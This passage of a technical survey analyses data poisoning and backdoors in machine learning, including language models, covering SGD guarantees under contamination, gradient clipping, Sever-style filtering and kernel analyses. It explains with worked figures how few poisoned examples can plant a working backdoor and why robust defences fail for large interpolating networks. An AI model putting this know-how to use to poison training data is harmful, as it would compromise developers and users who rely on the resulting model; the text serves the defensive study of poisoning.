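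The randomness does not have to be secret. The learner can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and predict label 1 if u is at most the probability it gives that label. If poisoning lowers this probability from 0.70 to 0.65, the prediction changes only when u lies between those values, which happens 5% of the time. Knowing u does not make an attacker any more able to change the prediction.

### Evidence from other inputs

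The impossibility argument for T assumes that clean examples elsewhere carry no information about T, but they often do. For instance, if nearby inputs have similar labels, a developer can infer the labels in a corrupted region from the clean examples around it.

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, use this idea to estimate a function whose slope has a known limit (a Lipschitz function). The attacker's best strategy is to concentrate the changed labels in a small region, where they can outnumber the clean ones. Zhao and Wan first compute a robust local estimate at each point, then replace the estimated function with the closest one that satisfies the slope limit. This correction uses clean data around the corrupted region and brings the average error close to the best possible.

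A small bound on the worst error over all inputs would rule out a backdoor, but it is hard to obtain when the inputs have many dimensions. If the slope is at most 1, the function can have a bump of height h and radius h. With k input dimensions, the bump contains about h^k of the inputs, and the attacker must change roughly a fraction h of their labels to hide it. This requires corrupting about h^(k+1) of the data, so an attacker who controls a fraction ε can hide a bump of height about ε^(1/(k+1)). The table compares this worst error with the root-mean-square error for ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Both columns ignore constants and the error that remains without an attack.

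| Input dimensions | Root-mean-square error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.30 |
| 784 | 0.001 | 0.98 |

Zhao and Wan prove that no estimator can improve on these rates. For a function with values between 0 and 1, a worst error of 0.98 rules out almost nothing. Even with N clean examples in k dimensions, the worst error is at least of order N^(−1/(k+2)), so reducing it to 0.1 in 784 dimensions would take about 10⁷⁸⁶ examples.

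The worst-case guarantee also requires the clean density to stay above some minimum wherever inputs can occur. If the density can approach zero, Zhao and Wan obtain only a trivial bound, because the attacker can target regions with almost no clean examples. Triggers usually lie in such regions. In this model the attacker can change only labels, but a real attacker can also choose the inputs.

A developer who knows something about the trigger can do better. If they know the phrase, they can collect clean documents that contain it, and 24,750 of these would reduce the local contamination rate of 250 poisoned documents to 1%. If they know that a certain kind of change should never affect the correct label, they can use that too. Manoj and Blum show that a learner who knows the set of possible triggers can train against all of them at once. With enough data, this either produces a classifier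 that resists the backdoor or reveals the poisoning because no classifier fits the training set. The set of possible triggers is easy to describe for small changes to an image, but for text it would have to include every rare phrase, and some rare phrases do change the correct answer.

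## What stochastic gradient descent reaches on contaminated data

Premise 4 is that the trained network is the estimator a robustness theorem describes. Ordinary training instead tries to minimise the average loss on the whole training set, including the poisoned examples. The available guarantees depend on how close SGD gets to that minimum.

### Global minima and stationary points

Let L_P(θ) be the average loss of the parameters θ on the clean distribution P, and L_Q(θ) the average loss on the contaminating distribution Q. With unlimited data, training minimises

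(1−ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ).

Suppose training finds the global minimum, θ̂, and let θ* be the best parameters for clean data. On the mixture θ̂ does at least as well as θ*, so a saving on the poison must offset any extra loss on clean data:

(1−ε)[L_P(θ̂) − L_P(θ*)] ≤ ε[L_Q(θ*) − L_Q(θ̂)].

If the loss lies between 0 and M, the right-hand side is at most εM, and the excess loss on clean data is at most εM/(1−ε). This argument needs neither convexity nor a robust estimator. For the error rate, M is 1, so at ε = 1% a network that minimised the error rate on the contaminated data would have a clean-data error rate at most 1.01 percentage points above that of the best network of the same architecture. With a finite training set, the inequality holds for the average over the clean training examples, and extending it to new inputs adds a complexity term.

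For a deep network of ordinary size, theory usually guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, not a global minimum. At an exact stationary point, the weighted clean and poison gradients cancel, so (1−ε)∇L_P(θ) = −ε∇L_Q(θ). If the average poison gradient has length at most G, the clean gradient has length at most εG/(1−ε). If training stops while the mixture's gradient still has length τ, the bound becomes (εG + τ)/(1−ε).

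A small clean gradient means that the clean loss is nearly flat at that point, but the loss could still be high. Either of two conditions on L_P ensures that a small gradient implies a loss close to the minimum. Strong convexity with constant μ means that the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is weaker and requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the excess loss. Some non-convex functions satisfy it, such as x² + 3 sin²x, but every stationary point of such a function must be a global minimum.

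| What training reaches | What the result needs | What follows for clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | Loss between 0 and M | Excess loss at most εM/(1−ε) |
| Stationary point | Poison gradients at most G | Gradient at most εG/(1−ε) |
| Stationary point | The same, and strong convexity | Distance from θ* at most εG/((1−ε)μ) |
| Stationary point | The same, and Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Excess loss at most ε²G²/(2μ(1−ε)²) |

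For ε = 1%, G = 1 and μ = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.10 and the excess loss is at most 0.0005. This bound on the excess loss is of order ε², which for small ε is much better than the global-minimum bound.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. A convex function defined for all parameter values has no upper bound unless it is constant, so a nonconstant loss that stays below M everywhere is not convex. Restricting the parameters to a bounded region allows a loss to be both convex and bounded, but it does not make a network's loss convex.

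### A loss with two valleys

A function of one parameter is enough to show how far these guarantees can diverge. Let the clean loss be (θ²−1)²/4 + 0.01θ, which has valleys near −1 and +1. The valley near −1 is slightly deeper. Let the poison loss be −θ, which pulls θ upwards with a gradient of constant size 1, and let ε be 2%. The mixture is then

0.98 × (θ²−1)²/4 − 0.0102θ.

The poison reverses the slight tilt, so the global minimum moves from −1.005 to 1.005. The clean loss rises by only 0.020. The poison loss differs by 2.01 between the two minima, so the inequality for global minima allows a rise of up to 0.041. The bound on the loss therefore holds despite the large shift in the parameter.

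The mixture has three stationary points.

| θ | Size of the clean gradient | Excess clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.995 | 0.0204 | 0.0001 |
| −0.010 | 0.0204 | 0.26 |
| 1.005 | 0.0204 | 0.020 |

The clean gradient is exactly εG/(1−ε) at all three points, so the gradient bound does not distinguish them. Gradient descent with small steps from −0.9 stops at −0.995 and never reaches the new global minimum. In this case, this protects the model because the parameters stay where the clean data put them.

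Gradient descent can also do much worse than the global minimum. If 0.3θ replaces 0.01θ in the clean loss, the left valley becomes much deeper. Poisoning then barely moves the global minimum, whose excess clean loss is below 0.0001, but it shifts the ridge between the valleys from 0.339 to 0.309. A descent that starts at 0.32 goes left on clean data and right on poisoned data, where it stops at 0.81 with an excess clean loss of 0.59. A theorem about the global minimum would therefore greatly understate the damage. However, the attacker needs luck or knowledge of the starting point, because only starts in a narrow interval end in a different valley.

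### Networks that fit every example

Large networks can often fit every training example. With squared loss, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output, so a network with no error on any example has zero gradient on every one. The gradient bound then becomes 0 ≤ εG/(1−ε), which holds for any amount of poison and gives no information about new inputs.

A network with zero training loss is said to interpolate the data. It is a global minimum of the training objective, since no loss is below zero, so SGD did not get stuck. This leaves the complexity term, which is usually vacuous for large networks. An interpolating network also gives the attacker's label on every poisoned training example, so it has memorised even the few contradictory examples that a robust estimator would treat as outliers.

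A backdoor works only if the memorised behaviour carries over to new inputs with the trigger. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) gives some evidence of how this happens. When training error is close to zero, the internal features of images with the same label tend to gather around a common mean. In a two-class experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs with 1% poison, the triggered images were indistinguishable from clean images of their true class in a projection of the pixels, but in the network's last layer of features they had moved towards the attacker's chosen class.

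Exact interpolation is impossible if identical inputs have different labels, which is common in text. Language models are also trained on most documents only once or a few times, and training usually stops when a planned budget runs out. For these models, the leftover gradient τ may be much larger than εG. The gradient bound is then nontrivial, but it mostly reflects unfinished training.

### Losses and gradients without a limit

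Standard training losses have no upper limit M. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, which goes to infinity as that probability approaches zero. For any loss that is never negative, the global-minimum argument still bounds the excess clean loss by εL_Q(θ*)/(1−ε), which depends on the poison only through ε and the poison's average loss under the best clean parameters, θ*. The attack on the 13-billion-parameter language model had an ε of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If its gibberish had an average loss of 20 per token under θ*, the excess clean loss at the global minimum would be at most about 0.00003 per token. An average excess this small, like a small H², is compatible with a working backdoor.

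Least-squares regression is much more vulnerable. Suppose 999 clean examples follow y = x, where each x is 1 or −1, and an attacker wants the fitted slope to be −1. At that slope, the clean gradients add up to −1,998. One poisoned example with x = 1 and y = −1,999 has a gradient of +1,998, which cancels them. The objective is convex, so a slope of −1 is now the global minimum.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, turn this cancellation into a general test. An attacker can make chosen parameters stationary exactly when some distribution of poisoned data has an average gradient that cancels the gradient from the clean data. In least squares with unrestricted data, the attacker can do this for any parameters at any ε above zero. In logistic regression, many parameters are reachable only when ε exceeds a threshold, because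 the poison's gradient has a limited component along the parameter vector.

That limit gives less protection than it may seem to. Take a logistic classifier with a single weight, where every clean example has an input of 1 and a positive label. Any positive weight classifies all the clean examples correctly. The attacker wants a weight of −0.01, which gets all of them wrong. At that weight, a clean example has a gradient of −0.50, while a positive example with an input of −128 has a gradient of about +28. The gradients cancel when such poisoned examples make up ε = 1.8% of the data. The attacker's weight is then again the global minimum, but of the logistic loss. A classifier that minimised the error rate itself would have lost at most 1.8 percentage points of accuracy on clean data, while this one loses all 100. SGD cannot minimise the error rate directly, because the error rate's gradient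 is zero almost everywhere.

If the attacker must keep inputs between −1 and 1, the poison gradient is at most about 0.50, and the same attack needs just over half of the data. Input size also partly explains why the one-example backdoor of Peinemann and colleagues works. Their theorem uses a poisoned example whose length grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples. Since ε = 1/n and the gradient is proportional to n, εG does not shrink as the developer adds clean data.

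The cancellation test also applies to deep networks, but there the simple thresholds only show when an attack on particular parameters must fail. Lu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They first altered a trained network's weights directly, which lowered its accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, and then designed poison to make those weights stationary. Their proven threshold for this target is about 0.3 poisoned images per clean image. With only 0.03 per clean image, they could not reach the exact target, but a new network trained from scratch still lost 13.7 points of accuracy. A threshold for one set of parameters therefore does not rule out other sets that are nearly as harmful.

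### What gradient clipping changes

The developer can set G by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than k to length k, so that no poisoned example can contribute more than k. When the task is to estimate a mean with squared loss, this gives the estimator in Huber's 1964 paper. In the earlier example with 10% of the data around 8, the usual threshold of k = 1.345 yields an estimate of 0.18, compared with 0.8 for the mean and 0.14 for the median.

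Developers of large models usually clip the average gradient of the batch rather than each example's gradient. This limits the size of each step but not how much a poisoned example can influence its direction. Suppose a batch has 999 clean gradients of 1 and one poisoned gradient of −1,000,000. The average is about −999, and clipping it to length 1 gives −1, a full step in the attacker's direction. If the developer clips each gradient to length 1 before averaging, the result is 0.998.

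Clipping each example's gradient also shortens the gradients of unusual honest examples, so the point where the clipped gradients cancel is generally not a stationary point of the original objective, even without poison. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, handle this bias by setting the threshold at a quantile of the clean gradient lengths. In their model, SGD processes one example at a time, and with probability ε an attacker replaces the gradient with an arbitrary one, which may depend on the current parameters.

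For strongly convex objectives, the paper bounds the distance between the parameters and the optimum. Without convexity, it bounds only the clean gradient, a result it calls "clearly less informative" because it does not limit the excess loss. If the clean gradients have finite variance and typical noise of size B, the bound on the root-mean-square gradient is proportional to √ε and is about 0.27B at ε = 1%.

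Merad and Gaïffas also trained networks with one hidden layer on real data sets with 2% corruption. Plain SGD was not robust. Fixed clipping thresholds helped but slowed training, and some runs failed to converge. A threshold based on recent gradient lengths reduced the test loss more steadily. *High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise and (L₀,L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) also separates convex from non-convex objectives, but for a milder problem in which the noise can be extreme but no adversary chooses it. Its result for non-convex objectives again covers only the average length of the gradient.

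### The same gap for the ρ̃-posterior

Replacing ordinary training with the ρ̃-posterior would not solve the problem. Khribch and Alquier prove a contamination bound for its variational version, but the bound applies to the distribution that minimises their objective over the whole variational family. Their optimisation theorem guarantees something weaker than reaching that minimiser.

Theorem 6 shows that, under certain conditions, the objective is strongly concave in the competitors for any fixed estimate. The competitors therefore have a single best response, which makes their side of the optimisation easy. The objective need not be convex in the estimate, so Corollary 8 bounds only a measure of the remaining gradient. The smallest average squared value of this measure over the first T steps shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many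 steps. The algorithm approaches a stationary point, but the theorem does not rule out one as poor as the right-hand valley in the example with the steeper tilt.

The theorem covers exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal and Poisson, and requires their Fisher information to stay above a positive minimum. Fisher information measures how much the distribution changes when the parameters change slightly. In the two-weight model y = abx + noise, the Fisher information is zero in the direction that leaves ab unchanged. Overparameterised networks have many such directions, so they violate the condition.

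Another condition is restrictive even for simple models. Let σ₀² be the minimum Fisher information and B² an upper bound on the average squared deviation of the data's summary statistic from its mean under the model. The theorem requires cσ₀² to exceed B²/4, where c is at most 1/4. If the data come from a distribution in the part of the family under study, that average squared deviation is at least σ₀² at the true parameter, so B² is at least σ₀² and the condition cannot hold. As stated, the theorem therefore excludes clean data from a correctly specified model, though a milder condition may be enough because the constants in the proof are looser than necessary.

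### Stability under poisoning

Instead of asking where training ends up, one can ask how much the result changes when the data change. Consider two runs of gradient descent from the same starting point, one on clean data and the other after an attacker has replaced a fraction ε of the examples. Assume that the loss is convex and smooth, that the step size η is small, and that no example's gradient is longer than C. A step on the shared examples then never moves the two sets of parameters further apart. The replaced examples add at most 2ηCε to the distance at each step. After T steps, the losses of the two models on any one example differ by at most

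2ηC²εT.

With η = 0.01, C = 1, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01%, the limit is 0.02. For SGD with random batches, the same limit holds on average over the choice of batches.

Unlike contamination bounds on average error, this bound covers every input whose gradient stays within C, including inputs that contain a trigger. Because of the factor T, the bound weakens as training continues. The corner-pixel backdoor against a linear classifier does not contradict the bound, because the attacker can make the trigger bright enough to push the gradient past any fixed C.

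When the loss is not convex, a gradient step can move two nearby points farther apart. Near the ridge of the double-well loss, each step multiplies a small distance between them by about 1 + η. With η = 0.01, a thousand steps would multiply it by about 21,000 if the runs stayed near the ridge. Small differences in the data can therefore determine which valley a run enters.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study training on n computers with m examples each, where an attacker has poisoned the data on f of the computers. They ask how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes and the poison stays the same. This quantity bounds the gap between the average loss on honest training data and the loss on new data, but it does not measure the direct effect of the poison.

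In their setting, a robust rule replaces the average gradient with the average of the n − f gradients that agree best. For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove that the change is at most

2ηC²T × (f/(n−f) + 1/((n−f)m)),

and that no better bound is possible apart from constants. With 100 computers, one of them poisoned, 1,000 examples on each, η = 0.01, C = 1 and T = 1,000, the first term contributes 0.20 and the second 0.0002. For strongly convex losses, their upper bound stops growing with T.

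The large term comes from the robust rule. Suppose three computers send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, and one of the last two is poisoned. The rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and gets 0.495. If one honest example changes the first gradient from 0 to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the average becomes −0.505, which reverses the direction of training. Plain averaging has no such jumps, and its stability bound for the same numbers is 0.0002. It may still converge to the attacker's answer despite this stability.

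Data poisoning does less harm here than an attacker who sends arbitrary gradients and reacts to honest computers' messages. Boudou and colleagues prove that when f is at least a third of n, such an attacker can cause a generalisation error larger than data poisoning can, by a factor of at least order (n−f)/√(f(n−2f)). A poisoner has to choose the poisoned examples before training begins, and those examples must produce gradients of the same smooth loss as honest ones.

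### Linearised networks

Under a particular scaling of the weights, each weight in a very wide network moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the changes in the weights. Training with squared loss then becomes a convex problem. Its solution depends on the data only through the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step on one would change the output on the other.

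*Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) applies this idea to networks with one hidden layer. It shows that SGD on a network of finite width is robust to poisoning if the kernel of the infinitely wide network separates the classes in a certain sense. The proof requires a minimum width, as is usual in this field, but also a maximum that depends on the data, so extra width does not automatically strengthen the guarantee.

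Granziol analyses a backdoor in kernel ridge regression, which corresponds to a linearised network with a penalty of strength λ on large changes in the weights. The attacker plants m nearly identical examples with label y among n training examples. Granziol assumes that the other examples have a negligible influence at the trigger. Writing ε for m/n, the poison changes the output at the trigger by

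k₀yε/(λ + kε),

where k₀ is the kernel similarity between the trigger input and the planted examples, and k is that of a planted example with itself. The table gives this change for y = 1 and k₀ = k = 1, where a change of 1 means that the attacker gets exactly the output they want.

| Penalty λ | ε = 0.00016% | ε = 0.01% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
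| 0.000001 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When ε is far below λ, the change is about ε/λ. This has the same form as the bound for strongly convex losses, with λ in place of the curvature. The model is therefore protected, even at the trigger, only when the contamination fraction is small relative to the penalty. As λ approaches zero, the network interpolates, and a single planted example is enough. A better optimiser would not help, as with the corner-pixel backdoor.

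The penalty weakens the effect of rare honest data as well as poison. With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.01, it halves the effect of 500 planted copies or of 500 honest examples of an unusual kind. The model would output only 0.002 for a single unusual honest example with label 1. Granziol proves a similar drawback for another defence, which penalises rapid changes in the loss as the input changes. Strengthening that penalty always reduces the model's effective degrees of freedom and increases its training error.

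Granziol also shows that a strong backdoor can be hard to see in this model. The poison makes the output steeper around the trigger, and the squared slope is proportional to the square of the backdoor's effect. For a Gaussian-shaped kernel, it is also proportional to the squared distance between the trigger input and the planted examples, so a backdoor with the same effect has a hundredth of the squared slope at a tenth of the distance.

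These results apply to ordinary networks only to the extent that the linear approximation holds. When a network learns new features during training, its kernel changes, and the poisoned data can influence that change. In Granziol's CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, features gathered around the attacker's class, an effect that a fixed kernel does not capture.

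## Robust gradient averaging and the non-convex problems it solves

Clipping each gradient limits how far one poisoned example can move the average that SGD follows, but many poisoned examples can still push it in the same direction. A more thorough defense is to replace the average with a robust estimate of the mean gradient. The estimator must work in as many dimensions as the model has parameters, and until 2016, every known efficient algorithm had an error that grew with the dimension.

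### Estimating a mean in many dimensions

Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 10,000 directions. A typical point lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean. An attacker places 1% of the data at a distance of 100, all in the same direction. Each of these points is about as far out as a typical clean point, but together they move the mean by 1. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can fail in the same way, with an error of order ε√d in d dimensions.

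The poisoned points can be detected as a group even if each one looks normal. To move the mean by δ, a fraction ε of the points must lie an average of δ/ε from the clean mean in some direction. This adds about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, the added variance is 100, compared with a variance of 1 for clean data. The filtering algorithm searches for this extra variance.

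1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could produce, stop and return the mean of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every point that reaches it, and return to step 1.

In the example, each poisoned point scores about 9,800, while even among a million clean points the highest score is about 36. More than 99% of the time, the random threshold therefore removes all the poison and no clean points. When the groups overlap, the filter also removes some clean points. On average, it still removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones, provided the poison accounts for at least half of the total score. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, with probability at least 2/3, the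 fraction of clean points lost over the whole run is at most a small multiple of ε.

The filter can't detect every shift. If we know only that the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, poison that adds about σ² to the variance may look like clean data. A shift of δ = σ√ε, for which δ²/ε = σ², may therefore go undetected. The filter's error is of this order in any dimension, given a sample of order d/ε up to logarithmic factors. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gave an early version of this result. It extended filtering from normal data to data with bounded variance and showed that the filter still rejects only a fraction of order ε of the good points.

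No estimator can guarantee an error smaller than order σ√ε under this assumption. For example, a clean distribution with 99% of its probability at 0 and 1% at 10 has mean 0.1 and variance about 1. An attacker who replaces the samples at 10 with zeros makes the data look as if they came from a distribution with mean 0.

### Robust gradient descent

The gradient of the clean loss is the mean of the clean examples' gradients, so a robust mean estimator can supply it. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, run ordinary gradient descent with such an estimate at every step. They require the estimate's error to be at most

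α‖θ − θ*‖ + β,

where θ* is the best parameter vector for clean data. The first term is needed because gradients usually vary more when the model is far from θ*. In linear regression, for instance, an example's gradient is its prediction error times its input, so larger errors spread the gradients out.

Suppose the clean loss is smooth and strongly convex with constant μ. With a suitable step size, each exact gradient step shrinks the distance to θ* by a fixed factor. The estimation error offsets part of this progress, but if α is below μ, the distance settles at no more than β/(μ − α). With μ = 1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.08, this bound is 0.1. If contamination pushes α above μ, the argument no longer guarantees progress. In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, the algorithm stayed at its starting point when ε was high enough.

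Their proof uses a fresh batch of data for every step, so the current parameters do not depend on the data used to estimate the gradient. They regard this as a theoretical convenience. They use a recursive method to estimate the mean under Huber contamination. It takes the ordinary average in the half of the directions with the least variance, then repeats the procedure on the other half.

Prasad and colleagues tested their method on three convex problems. In linear regression with ε = 10%, its error stayed near 0.1 as the number of dimensions grew, while the errors of the competing methods rose. In the classification test, ordinary logistic regression got nearly every clean label wrong in high dimensions. In the third test, which was to reconstruct photographs of faces hidden behind ten randomly placed blocks, their method had an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares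 and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

### Sever

Estimating a robust gradient at every step is slow. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm that runs the filter only after training has finished. The algorithm trains a model as usual, computes each example's gradient at the resulting parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes examples with large components in that direction and trains again, repeating until the filter removes nothing.

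Once Sever stops removing points, the remaining gradients have small variance in every direction, so their average must be close to the average clean gradient. Training has already made the remaining average nearly zero, so the average clean gradient is small too. If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction at all parameter values, then with probability at least 9/10 Sever reaches a point where the average clean gradient has length at most γ + O(σ√ε), where γ is the length of the gradient that training leaves on its own objective. This bound does not depend on the dimension or the size of the poisoned gradients.

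If the parameters lie in a region of radius r and the clean loss is convex, the gradient bound limits the excess clean loss to order (σ√ε + γ)r. With strong convexity μ, the limit is of order (εσ² + γ²)/μ. For ε = 1%, σ = r = μ = 1 and γ = 0, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Without convexity, only the bound on the gradient remains. Like stationary-point bounds for plain SGD, it can hold at a poor local minimum as well as a good one.

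Finding a global minimum of the filtered loss would restore a bound on the clean loss even without convexity. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) derives such bounds from gradients that can be estimated robustly at every parameter value. If the gradient of the filtered loss is within ρ of the clean gradient throughout a ball of radius R, the difference between the two losses varies by at most 2ρR across the ball. The filtered loss's global minimum therefore has an excess clean loss of at most 2ρR. Sever checks the gradients only at the point where it stops, and SGD need not find a global minimum.

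The original experiments used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. Diakonikolas and colleagues designed the outliers to evade simpler filters, such as those that remove examples with a large loss or gradient.

| Task | Outliers | Error without outliers | Sever | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting drug activity | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |
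| Detecting spam | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% |

The drug figures are mean squared errors and the spam figures are error rates. Most of the simpler filters did worse on the regression tasks than no filter, because they mainly removed good data. With 3% outliers in the spam data, Sever's error reached 13.5%. The classifier had fitted some of the outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter missed them. The filter could detect them only after other outliers had been removed, and a third round of filtering brought the error down to at most 7.4%.

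### Filtering the gradients of a large network

*Sever* describes the algorithm as suitable for non-convex models such as neural networks, but none of its experiments used one. A network that fits every training example has zero gradients on clean examples and outliers alike. The gradients then have no variance, so the filter removes nothing and any backdoor stays in the network. Filters on a network's learned features avoid this problem, because the features don't go to zero when the training error does.

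The sample size is another obstacle. Sever's theorem requires on the order of d/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the gradients. For the language-model attack, with d = 13 billion parameters and ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, that is about 8 × 10¹⁵ documents. The actual training set had about 156 million.

Even with enough data, filtering does not always improve on the bound for ordinary training. If no poisoned gradient is longer than G, that bound is about εG. Sever's bound is about σ√ε, which is smaller only when G exceeds σ/√ε, ignoring constants. At ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, this threshold is about 800σ. If clean gradients vary equally in all 13 billion directions, their typical length is about 114,000σ, so poisoned gradients of ordinary length can easily exceed it. But Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real gradients often vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest.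 Poisoned gradients of ordinary length may then be only a few σ long, in which case filtering would not improve the bound.

### When every stationary point is good enough

A non-convex problem can still have a useful guarantee, and the filter's task is an example. One way to estimate a mean robustly is to give each data point a weight of at most 1/((1−ε)n) and choose the weights that minimise the largest variance in any direction. This objective is not convex, since in one dimension it is the variance, which is concave in the weights.

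Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, prove that every stationary point is nevertheless close to optimal if ε is below 1/3. Its largest variance is at most

(1−ε)²/(1−3ε)²

times the minimum. This factor is 1.04 at ε = 1%, 1.65 at 10% and 49 at 30%. From 1/3 onwards, some local minima can be arbitrarily bad, although gradient descent from a carefully chosen start still works for any ε below 1/2.

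Robust linear regression is harder. Its corresponding objective can have arbitrarily bad stationary points even when ε is very small. Zhu and colleagues get around them by replacing the gradient with a *generalised quasi-gradient*, a vector g(q) computed at the current weights q. It has the property that, for any other permitted weights p,

if g(q)·(q − p) ≤ 0, then F(q) ≤ C × F(p),

where F is the objective and C is a constant. In other words, if g gives no reason to move from q towards p, then q is already at most C times worse than p. An algorithm that follows g until it finds no further reason to move towards the weights of the clean data must end near the optimum.

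Zhu and colleagues find such a vector, with C = 4, for the part of the regression objective that measures how heavy the tails of the inputs are. For normally distributed inputs, it works for ε up to about 3.7%. An efficient algorithm requires stronger assumptions about the tails. Under those assumptions, they reduce the regression error from order √ε to order ε.

The non-convexity in these problems comes from choosing which data to trust. The regression model is linear, and finding its coefficients is a convex problem once the weights on the data are fixed. One can apply the same filter to a deep network's gradients at fixed parameters, but the theorem does not cover local minima of the network's own loss.

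### Using curvature to rule out bad points

For some models, the loss is non-convex in the parameters, but every local minimum is also a global minimum. A simple example is f(u) = (u² − 1)², where u² is an estimate of a number whose true value is 1. The gradient is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The second derivative is −4 at 0, so a small step away from 0 lowers the loss. It is 8 at −1 and 1, so these points are minima, and both give the correct value, u² = 1.

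A second-order stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate second-order stationary point under strong contamination. The algorithm treats the gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, as means over examples and estimates both robustly. The clean gradient at the final point is of order σ_g√ε, and any downward curvature is at most of order σ_H√ε, where σ_g and σ_H measure how much the clean gradients and Hessians vary.

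Earlier work had robustly estimated only the gradient and perturbed the parameters at random to escape bad points. With d parameters, that approach guaranteed only that the downward curvature was at most of order (εd)^(1/5). For a million parameters and ε = 1%, that bound is about 6, compared with 0.1 for the newer method, ignoring constants. The newer method needs on the order of d²/ε examples, and Li and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the factor d². For 13 billion parameters and ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, that is about 10²⁶ examples.

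The main application is low-rank matrix sensing, which means recovering an unknown low-rank matrix M from random measurements, each a weighted sum of M's entries. Because M has low rank, it can be written as UUᵀ for some U with few columns, and the algorithm searches for U. Many U give the same M, which makes the loss non-convex. But every second-order stationary point of the clean loss gives the correct M, as in the one-number example.

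The algorithm tolerates an ε of order 1/(κ³r³), where r is the rank and κ, which is at least 36, grows when M's components differ greatly in size. Even at rank 1, this is no more than about 0.002%, ignoring constants. If the clean measurements contain no noise, the algorithm recovers M exactly despite the poisoned data, because all clean gradients are zero at the true M. Their spread, and with it the error of the robust estimate, therefore shrinks to zero as the algorithm approaches M.

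This good behaviour of the loss is fragile. Li and colleagues cite work showing that an adversary can create bad second-order stationary points for ordinary training just by adding extra correct measurements.

ReLU networks do not have the required structure in general. Suppose every unit in a hidden layer receives a negative input on every training example. The units all output zero, and small changes to their weights do not change this. If the output bias is optimal, the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, yet the network makes the same prediction for every input. Similarly, in the double-well loss with the steeper tilt, a curvature test excludes the ridge between the valleys but not the worse valley.

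### Neurons and shallow networks

Some very small networks do have a helpful structure. Consider a single neuron that computes z = w·x and outputs z if it is positive and cz otherwise, with c between 0 and 1. This is a leaky ReLU. Clean labels come from a neuron with weights w*, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss is not convex in w. But because the output always rises with z, at a slope of at least c, each clean example's gradient pushes w in a direction that reduces its component of the error. If the inputs have a mean square of 1 in every direction, it follows that

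‖∇L_P(w)‖ ≥ c²‖w − w*‖.

A small clean gradient therefore implies accurate weights. With c = 0.5, a method that reduces the clean gradient to 0.01 also brings w within 0.04 of w*, no matter how the attacker has changed the labels or inputs of the poisoned examples.

With an ordinary ReLU, c is 0 and the inequality gives no information. The inequality also fails for any network with two different hidden units in the same layer. Swapping the two units, together with their connections, gives a second set of parameters with identical predictions. The clean gradient is zero at both sets of parameters, even though they are far apart.

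Wang, Mianjy and Arora's guarantee for wide networks with one hidden layer relies instead on training being nearly convex. Neither property holds for a deep network that learns new features during training.

### How disagreement among honest users limits robustness

Robust averaging relies on the assumption that variance is bounded. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that this assumption is unrealistic for models trained on text from millions of people. The paper adapts a lower bound on the error of any averaging rule when honest contributions differ widely.

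Suppose N users each submit a vector of length at most Δ, and f of them are dishonest, with f less than half of N. An averaging rule must estimate the average of the honest vectors. Suppose also that N − f users submit −Δu and the other f submit +Δu, where u is a unit vector. These submissions are consistent with at least two possibilities for which users are dishonest.

- The f users who submitted +Δu are dishonest. The honest average is then −Δu.
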